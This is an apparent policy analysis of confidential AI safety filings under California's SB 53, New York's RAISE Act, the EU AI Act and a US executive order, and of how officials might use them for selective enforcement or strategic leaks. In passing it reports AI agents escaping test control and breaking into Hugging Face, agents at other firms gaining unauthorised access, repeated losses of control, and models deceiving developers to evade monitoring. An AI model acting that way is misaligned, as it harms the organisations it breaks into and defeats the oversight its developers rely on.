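# Selective enforcement and strategic leaking using AI developers' confidential safety filings

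## What AI developers report to governments in confidence

Since 2024, California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems to tell governments about some of the dangers of their products. The US federal government also runs a voluntary scheme. American law calls these companies frontier developers, or developers for short. They publish part of what they report and send the rest to a government office in confidential safety filings, which are reports on incidents, risks or safeguards that the public cannot obtain on request. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that publishing such documents could endanger the public or make it harder to deal with an incident.

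Someone who distrusts the officials holding the files can build an argument against this arrangement from four premises:

1. Filings record possible violations of law, along with facts that would embarrass the developer.
2. Officials choose which violations to pursue.
3. Officials can release the rest of what they hold, or threaten to.
4. Some officials will use these powers to reward developers that go along with them and to punish developers that criticise them.

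If all four are true, a duty to report dangers gives the government leverage over the companies that report them, and the most leverage over the most candid company. That company would then have a good reason to disclose less.

The four premises combine wider arguments about state power over AI companies and apply them to filings. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, makes a closely related argument in its *Complaint* (2026), a freedom-of-information suit against four federal offices. It objects that the government reviews new models under rules nobody outside can read, so the public cannot tell whether special access comes from "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria". The four premises concern developers' secrets rather than the government's. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* (2025) argued more generally that New York's bill would strengthen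 the executive at the legislature's expense. Legislators have since rewritten the version it criticized.

Suppose two developers each submit an incident report a week late. The attorney general's freedom to sue both, one or neither is called enforcement discretion. Choosing not to act on a known violation is forbearance, most of which is innocent because no office has enough lawyers to pursue every violation. Suing only one company is selective enforcement if the reason is unrelated to the lateness, for instance if the other company's chief executive praised the governor. It is also retaliation if the attorney general sues the company because of something it said or published.

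Officials can harm a developer without suing it. An agency uses official publicity when it issues a damaging press statement under its own name. An official makes a strategic leak by giving the same facts to a reporter, without authority or acknowledgement, to gain an advantage over the company. An official's leverage is how much more a developer expects to lose by refusing the official's wish than by complying. A damaging filing increases leverage by raising the expected loss from refusing. If refusal would cost a developer $50 million in fines, lost contracts and bad press, and compliance would cost $20 million, the official has $30 million of leverage.

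How much damaging material governments hold depends on what the reporting rules make developers write down.

### California: incidents and internal use

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million.

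Large developers must publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability or danger (a risk threshold). They also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They may black out trade secrets and security details in both documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the full version in their own files for five years. An official who reads the published version can still see roughly what to ask for.

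Developers' confidential filings include reports of critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which answers to the Governor. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was related to the company's internal use of the model.

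Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

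A risk is "catastrophic" if it is foreseeable and material and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This high bar should keep the number of incident reports small. The first three kinds of event need an injury or a disaster. Only the fourth could plausibly occur in an ordinary year, and deciding whether it has happened takes many judgement calls. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with their usual safeguards off. The agents found a way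 to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in alone is not on California's list, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had to ask whether the agents had deceived the company, and whether a test of hacking skill counts as a test designed to provoke such deception. A confidential report would have added little to anyone's leverage in this case, because OpenAI published its own 37-page account within weeks.

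Summaries of internal risk are a more likely source of trouble. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It sends these summaries even when nothing has gone wrong, and they can cover models that no outsider has seen. Narayan notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 does not prescribe its length or contents. A cautious legal department could write one that reveals little, although a materially misleading statement is a violation.

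A third set of documents comes from staff. Employees who manage incident risk may report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the law. The company does not write these reports and may never see them, so they are not strictly filings, but the state protects them in the same way.

All three sets of documents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists have no right under that Act to obtain them. The codified text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know", but only for reports related to internal use. That restriction doesn't cover an incident report about a model already on sale. The reporting section also sets no penalty for an official who leaks a document, so any punishment would have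 to come from other law.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. Californians elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor, so different elected officials oversee the office that collects the filings and the office that enforces the law. An official who wanted to use a filing to get a favour by threatening a lawsuit would often need the other office's cooperation, but would not need it to leak the filing.

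### New York: earlier reports and a stronger office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same size thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's current reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), differ from California's mainly in timing and in how much discretion they give the receiving office.

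| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
| Danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
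| Internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
| Staff who may read internal-use reports | Those with a specific need to know | Those with authorisation to know |

The 72-hour clock can start at "reasonable belief", so a developer may have to file while its engineers are still arguing about what happened. First accounts of accidents are often wrong. Both states let the developer send an amended report later, but neither reporting section provides for destroying the original, so the office can end up holding both the mistaken version and the correction.

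New York's office can also expand what developers must report without a vote in the legislature. The New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as information on the aftermath of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California gave its agency no comparably broad power. The Reason Foundation's complaint about executive power therefore still partly applies after the rewrite.

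The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The records exemption in the reporting section covers incident reports and risk assessments but does not mention these ownership lists.

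The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It is now called DIGIT and opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to bring cases. DIGIT can itself fine a developer for a missing or false registration, but the Attorney General has to sue over a missing incident report, under the provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. New York thus separates collection from enforcement, much as California does.

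### The European Union: collector and enforcer in one

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the American state laws share their core priorities with international approaches, above all the safety framework. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, as adopted, providers of such models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

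Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. A company that signs the code agrees to send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories also give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market, whereas the public gets summaries at most. Signing is voluntary, but a company must report serious incidents whether or not it signs.

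Europe's files are therefore likely to be fuller than California's, and providers submit them with every new model. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But the Commission both receives the reports and enforces the rules, and from August 2026 it can fine providers of general-purpose models. California and New York separate these two roles, which would hinder a single official hostile to a developer.

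### The US federal government: access by agreement

The US government has relied on developers' consent. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order ties the 30 days to this limited release, which comes before the public launch, although some press accounts tie them to the launch itself. The order also rules out using the framework as the basis for a compulsory licence.

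So the developer gives the government the model itself, which officials can then examine. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they trained it on, and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The answers would be confidential safety filings much like those in the states, except that no statute requires the company to provide them.

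The government also holds its own test results, which the developer did not write and sees only if an agency shares them. The order gives the developer no right to file a correction. Much of this testing has fallen to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that used to publish some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. If the Journal's unnamed sources were right, findings that CAISI would once have published for every company it tested are now kept in government files, and an official could disclose one company's results while withholding another's.

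The government's promises in return are hard to establish. The order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure terms but creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need to rely on a contract or some other law for protection. The terms are secret. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete. A day later, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others met officials to go over what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes as the current draft. She reports that the White House had no plans to publish it.

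Cooperation may also be less voluntary than the term suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes, and a company deciding whether to cooperate will take that into account.

On the first premise, reporting to federal agencies deserves more concern than reporting to states. Federal agencies can get the model, answers to their questions and their own test results, under rules that only the participants have seen. California and New York receive short documents that the developers write themselves, and the rules for those filings are public.

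### Where a filing may lawfully travel

Officials can legally share a filing well beyond the office that received it. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The sender must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but need not notify the developer or get its consent. The Legislature has 120 members, and the law does not limit a report to any committee.

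There are good reasons for this freedom. A disaster agency that learns of a model helping someone make a pathogen ought to be able to call the federal government. But each transfer adds people who could leak the report and makes a leak harder to trace. It can also change which disclosure law applies. SB 53's exemption is from California's records act, which does not bind federal agencies. A copy held by a federal agency comes under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so the agency would need one of that law's own exemptions to withhold it, such as the one for confidential business information.

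California's list of what officials may pass on omits summaries of internal risk, but New York's DIGIT may send both incident reports and such summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. It must also consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Before sharing either, DIGIT may weigh trade secrets and security but doesn't have to. A developer working in both states will probably send them much the same summary, so from January 2027 the federal government or another state could get from New York a document that California's rules appear to stop its own officials from sharing. Reports that DIGIT passes on remain exempt from New York's own records law.

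Narayan proposes that New York use this power systematically. Under his proposal, states would exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already share, which would need no new legislation. The exchange has a clear safety rationale, since a dangerous model can cause harm across state borders. It would also increase the number of offices that hold the same sensitive file.

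Federal law could change who receives the filings. Both states may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reporting instead of their own. A developer that chose this route would not have to report to California, but would still have to send New York a copy when it filed the federal report. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* says that Illinois has a similar provision, and suggests that such clauses make courts less likely to find the state laws displaced by a future federal one. Executive Order 14409 is not an obvious candidate for the federal standard, because it deals with access to models before release and sets no duty to report incidents.

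The state laws may not survive in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. An earlier executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought California's and New York's could be prime targets. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). New York was nonetheless registering developers in mid-November.

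California has not yet published how many incident reports it holds. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first official summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, but so few companies are above the threshold that an informed reader may be able to guess some of the names.

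## How a safety report becomes a potential violation

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report certain incidents, and avoid misleading statements. Neither law sets a required level of safety for AI models, so an accident with a model, however serious, does not in itself break either one. A prompt and honest incident report usually gives the official who receives it proof that the developer obeyed the law.

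But the report may also show that the developer failed in another duty. For example, the developer may have known about the incident for a month before reporting it, or told the public that such an incident could not happen. The argument about leverage depends on how often filings reveal failures like these and how much they harm the developer.

### What the laws punish

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that:

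- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that falls short of the law's requirements;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its safety framework;
- fails to follow its own safety framework.

Smaller developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

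SB 53's duty to report includes a 15-day deadline, so the Attorney General could treat a late report as a failure to report, even though the law does not list lateness as a separate violation. The ban on misleading statements is not limited to public ones, so a misleading confidential filing can also violate it.

Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a developer runs a model for 60 days without a safeguard it promised, the state could argue that this is one violation or 60.

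Developers have one explicit defence, which is that a false statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless statement would fail that test. The defence covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework has no equivalent protection, although it can argue that its reading was correct. A California Assembly analysis lists this exemption among amendments that also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

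New York's fines start at $1 million for a first violation and rise to as much as $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The summary describes a similar ban on misleading statements but mentions no good-faith exception. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership disclosure or to correct false information in it.

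The European Union can impose much larger fines. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that took proper care has a defence.

### From a date to a lawsuit

Suppose a model deceives its developer on 1 March, and the developer reports the incident to California on 30 March. The report must give the date of the incident, but it doesn't have to say when the developer discovered it. An official sees the 29-day gap and asks when the developer found out.

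If the company discovered the deception on 20 March, it reported on time. If an engineer described it in a message on 3 March, the deadline was arguably 18 March and the report was 12 days late. The Attorney General could subpoena the messages, sue in civil court and try to show that the earlier date was more likely than not correct. The judge would then decide how severe the violation was.

The developer's report would be part of the state's evidence. SB 53 gives developers no immunity for what they report. American aviation law is more protective. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use a report that a pilot files with NASA's safety reporting system to punish that pilot, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

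### Vague terms and self-written promises

Most disputes would be harder to settle than one about a missed deadline, because the laws and frameworks use terms that reasonable people can apply differently.

Officials can dispute when a developer discovered an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local (2026). If SB 53 had required a report, the state could have argued for an earlier discovery date than OpenAI's. In New York, the reporting period can start when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, which gives officials even more room to argue.

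In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that SB 53 had made OpenAI's commitment to use them legally binding.

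OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

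The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which the Midas Project itself published, reports that two other AI commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same conclusion.

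Whichever reading is right, OpenAI's position has a weakness because the company explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, when it could have clarified the framework beforehand. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

OpenAI wrote in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high threshold, but applied the label as a precaution. A less cautious developer could have waited for firmer evidence, left the model in a lower category and avoided the complaint. Rules of this kind can punish a company for being cautious, which complicates the critics' case and gives some support to the claim that such rules discourage candour.

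The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no public sign that it has brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

**Was the safeguard adequate?** In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risks to "acceptable" levels, and it bases decisions about thresholds partly on "a holistic judgment". It sorts models into three risk tiers but describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. These terms are loose enough that an official could question almost any decision and OpenAI could defend it.

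In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to its major models since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices met the rules.

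This complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the risk summary that SB 53 requires with each new model. A developer can include the summary in a longer document, so OpenAI might argue that its published cybersecurity evaluations qualify. That argument is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI could point out that the newer framework promises to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI may have failed to publish the assessments or, if it did not make them, failed to follow its framework.

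More precise commitments would make violations easier to prove. Gallagher describes a rule xAI published in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. A later xAI model scored 49%.

Developers therefore have a reason to keep their binding promises vague. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thin compliance document with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its detailed commitments in a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI now also has two documents. Breaking a voluntary promise does not necessarily violate SB 53, but the developer may have misled the public about how it manages risk, which the law also forbids.

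California has not yet decided how much detail it expects in frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the early choices that will shape the law. Until the state decides, a determined official could allege many violations of a vague framework, though few would be easy to prove.

### Four groups of contents

An official looking for something to use against a developer could sort its filings into four groups.

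| Group | Invented example | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | An incident report that admits the company discovered the incident 40 days earlier | The state would probably win without much further evidence |
| Arguable violations | A summary describing safeguards that may not have been "appropriate" | The outcome depends on disputed facts or wording |
| Lawful but embarrassing facts | Agents that escaped a test environment dozens of times and injured nobody | No violation, but customers and investors would be alarmed |
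| Harmless facts | A routine assessment that found no change in risk | Nothing to pursue or publicise |

Clear violations are probably rare, because large developers have lawyers check what they send. Arguable violations and embarrassing facts are likely much more common, since a useful risk assessment largely describes what might go wrong. A developer that writes detailed quarterly summaries will give officials more of this material than one that writes a bland paragraph.

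Different laws can also classify the same fact differently. California's emergency office said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but in November 2026 the state's Attorney General sued the company over the attack under older laws.

### One fact, several laws

SB 53 states that its duties add to those in other laws and leave existing remedies intact. Developers face larger risks from some of those laws than from SB 53.

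Consumer protection law is the most readily available alternative to SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. These allegations resemble two SB 53 violations, making misleading statements and failing to follow one's own rules, but Bonta does not need SB 53 to make them.

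California's unfair-competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than $1 million, but a court can count violations by the number of people misled. The maximum for 1,600 violations is $4 million, and OpenAI has far more than 1,600 customers in California. The law also covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could try to present an SB 53 violation as an unfair-competition violation too.

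The complaint also shows how information given to an official can end up in a lawsuit. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI appears to have disclosed this during an investigation, not in an SB 53 filing, but a number in a quarterly summary could be used in the same way. Withholding information did not protect OpenAI either, because Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

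Other states can use their own consumer laws. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that its conduct may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had already sued the company and Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages.

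A confidential risk summary could also help private plaintiffs show what a developer knew about a danger and when. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025 claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Another plaintiff's complaint, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), includes claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Although the summary is exempt from public-records requests, a plaintiff can still ask the developer for its own copy during a lawsuit.

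A filing could affect how courts define reasonable care. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53's catastrophic-risk standard gives regulators and courts a duty of care to judge developers by. On that view, a plaintiff might use a developer's framework as a standard and its filings as evidence that it fell short. SB 53 does not itself let members of the public sue a developer for violating its framework, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a court to treat the framework as a standard of care.

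Securities law adds another risk because it forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that would matter to them. Suppose a developer warns shareholders that it "could" lose control of a model after reporting to California that it already had. The Securities and Exchange Commission or a group of shareholders could compare the warning with the report and argue that the warning was misleading. They would still have to show that the omitted fact was important enough to affect investors' decisions, and shareholders who sued would also have to show that the omission caused their losses.

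### An invented example

Imagine a developer worth $500 billion, with $50 billion in annual revenue. In one quarter it sends California filings that contain four possible violations:

1. It reported an incident 15 days after its safety team confirmed it, but 24 days after an engineer first described it in a message.
2. Staff used a model for three weeks after it met a risk threshold and before the promised safeguards were ready.
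3. Monitoring of that model failed several times, although the company had publicly called its monitoring continuous.
4. The developer never sent California an earlier risk assessment, because a manager considered it a draft.

The developer has an answer to each of these. Suppose that the Attorney General nevertheless has a 70% chance of proving each one, and that a court would impose the maximum fine every time the state won. The sums are:

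- maximum fine: 4 × $1 million = $4 million
- expected fine: 4 × 0.7 × $1 million = $2.8 million

The company takes in about $5.7 million an hour, so the expected fine would equal half an hour's revenue. A court would impose a smaller fine if it judged the violations minor. In New York, fines for similar violations could reach $10 million if a court treated one as a first violation and the other three as later ones.

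The maximum fine in the European Union would be 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. This is 375 times the California maximum and large enough to worry a board of directors. But it is not directly comparable to California's expected fine of $2.8 million, because it is a maximum and the Commission would first have to prove a violation of the EU's own rules.

An official might care more about winning at least one claim than about the size of the fine. If the four outcomes were independent, the state's chance of losing all four claims would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. They would not be fully independent, because the same judge would probably hear all four claims and might take a similar view of each. If the state could only win all four or lose all four, its chance of losing would be 30%. The state would therefore have at least a 70% chance of a ruling that the developer had broken an AI safety law.

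### Limits on the supply of violations

Few incidents qualify for reporting under California's SB 53. While that remains true, incident reports will contain few violations, and an official looking for one to misuse could wait a long time. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Agents at Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

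The European definition is wider. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. California could also widen its definition. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A wider definition would better protect the public and give officials more reports to search for violations.

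The state also has limited time to sue over a possible violation. SB 53 sets no deadline, but California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, so an official could not accumulate a decade of late reports and threaten to sue over all of them at once. The limit for unfair-competition claims is four years, so the same facts may support a threat to sue for longer. No legal deadline applies to the use of embarrassing facts, although most become less interesting as newer models replace the old ones.

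Officials can also find violations without confidential filings. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events so far fit that prediction. The Midas Project based its complaints on documents OpenAI had published, and Attorney General Bonta used subpoenas to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He also said he was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

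A hostile official with subpoena power could therefore target even a developer that had filed nothing. Filings would help the official most with matters that outsiders cannot see, especially the developer's internal use of unreleased models, because they would show which documents to demand.

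## How officials choose which violations to pursue

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had about 1,000 enforcement officials when Scott Kimpel, a former SEC lawyer, told International Business Times that they "can't possibly go after every single case of wrongdoing". Officials must therefore choose which violations to pursue, and this discretion gives them power over companies even when every case they bring has merit.

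American law lets agencies choose which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court said that an agency must weigh whether a violation occurred, whether the agency is likely to win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the resources. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) quotes the ruling to explain why the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has so much freedom. An official could also use these factors to hide a political motive, since at least one of them will support almost any choice.

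### From the inbox to the settlement

Several officials would handle a filing under California's SB 53 before it had any consequences for the developer, and each could make decisions on ordinary or political grounds.

| Step | Who decides | Ordinary grounds | Political version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the filing | Staff at the Office of Emergency Services | Reports of the gravest dangers come first | A critic's report gets a line-by-line reading |
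| Pass it on | The same office | Another agency needs the facts | Only the critic's report goes to the Attorney General |
| Open a case | The Attorney General's office | Severity, evidence, available lawyers | An ally's late report stays in a drawer |
| Choose the claims | The Attorney General | Which laws fit the facts | The critic faces one claim for each day of lateness, the ally one in all |
| Settle or drop the case | The Attorney General | Repairs, cooperation, the cost of a trial | The ally gets easier terms |

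A judge sets the fine if a case goes to trial, so the Attorney General has the most freedom over cases that end earlier. The EPA's discretion lasts even longer because, as Heitz and colleagues note, the agency can decide whether to collect a penalty after a court has imposed it.

Politics can affect which violations officials pursue even when nobody gives an order. Members of Congress influence the EPA's budget, and some EPA staff hope to work later for politicians or lobbying firms. A cautious employee may therefore leave a powerful company's case until last. In California, staff at the Office of Emergency Services know that their agency answers to the Governor, and the Attorney General is a politician who may want higher office.

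The early steps are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Lawsuits are public, so journalists can compare them, but an official who skims a report and files it away leaves almost no record of that decision. Because SB 53 filings are confidential, nobody outside the government can point to a similar report that officials did not pursue.

### Two developers with the same late report

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each report the same kind of incident to California 12 days late, in nearly the same words. Alder's chief executive has spent the year calling the Attorney General incompetent, while Birch's has praised the Attorney General at campaign events. The Attorney General sues Alder but not Birch.

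Several facts could justify what looks like selective enforcement. Alder may have missed two earlier deadlines. Birch may have reported its own lateness and handed over its internal messages, while Alder made investigators wait for them. A whistleblower may have said that Alder's managers delayed the report on purpose. The companies could have behaved differently even though their filings were identical. The office might also have had only one lawyer free, and so could pursue only one of them.

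If the Attorney General would still have sued Alder after the two chief executives swapped speeches, the choice reflects a legitimate priority, even if the Attorney General enjoyed making it. Otherwise, it is selective enforcement and also retaliation, even though Alder broke the law.

Outsiders can't observe what the office would have done if the speeches had been swapped, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. A rule that the office published in January, such as "we will sue over a second late report", is good evidence of a real priority if the office applies it to everyone. A reason that officials first mention after Alder complains is weaker evidence. Vague criteria also need a close look. "Cooperation" is a sound reason for leniency if it means producing documents quickly, but not if it means endorsing the Governor's AI bill.

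A pattern across several cases would help show that an office is targeting critics, but there are very few large developers. Suppose six of them file equally late reports, two of the six are critics, and the office has the staff for two lawsuits. If it chose at random, it would sue exactly the two critics about 7% of the time. Suing those two would therefore be suspicious but not proof of targeting, and courts require more before they will stop a case. If the office brought only one lawsuit, it would pick a critic by chance one time in three.

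### Why penalty counts mislead

Researchers who study older forms of regulation have far more cases to work with, but they can't simply count penalties and see who has the most. A recorded violation depends on what the company did and also on what officials noticed and chose to write down:

recorded violations = actual violations × share detected × share of those recorded

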